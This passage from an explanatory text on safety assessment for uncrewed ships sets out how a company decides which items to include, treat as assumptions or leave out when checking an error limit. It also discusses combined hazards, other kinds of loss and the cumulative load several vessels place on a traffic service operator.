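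2. **State as an assumption** anything that could change the verdict but is beyond the company's control. Give each assumption a limit, a person who monitors it and a response for when it no longer holds.
3. **Leave out** everything else.

Hollnagel and Woods similarly drew the boundaries of joint cognitive systems according to what matters for keeping control and what the system itself can control. The company can find out which items could change the verdict by replacing each with a bad but plausible version and repeating the calculation. The table shows the results for centre A, where the flag state's limit is 1 error in 5,000 encounters, or 2 in 10,000.

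| Item | Bad but plausible version | Errors left | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal radar | Out of service | 5 | Include |
| Operators' training | They correct 70% of errors instead of 90% | 3 | Include |
| Small boats without AIS | So many that the automation's errors triple | 3 | State as an assumption |
| Port's cargo booking system | Out of service for a day | 1 | Leave out |

The rule is more precise than the numbers it relies on. The ship just passes at a correction rate of 80%, which leaves 2 errors, and fails at 75%. Few companies have records good enough to tell the two rates apart. If a plausible error in an estimate would change the result, the company should include the item or find better evidence.

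Testing one item at a time can also miss hazards that arise from combinations of items. For example, a failure in the seemingly irrelevant booking system could delay the ship by a day, and a manager under pressure could then let it sail before technicians have repaired the coastal radar. An analysis of the company's decisions, for instance with STPA, might identify this sequence, which the table would not show. The company should also redraw the boundary after incidents and near misses, which may reveal items missing from the table.

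The calculation also counts only errors in encounters with other ships, so it would not count sailing past a life raft as an error. The company therefore has to repeat the calculation for each kind of loss, including harm to people unconnected with the ship.

The rule fails most clearly when ships that are each acceptable alone create too great a burden together. Suppose a traffic service operator can handle 30 radio exchanges an hour and already has 26 at peak times. Each uncrewed vessel adds one, so the fifth causes an overload, yet every owner can truthfully show that one more exchange an hour makes little difference. The vessels may have five different flag states, none of which sees the total. The port or the coastal state is better placed to set a limit, such as allowing only four uncrewed vessels to move at peak times.
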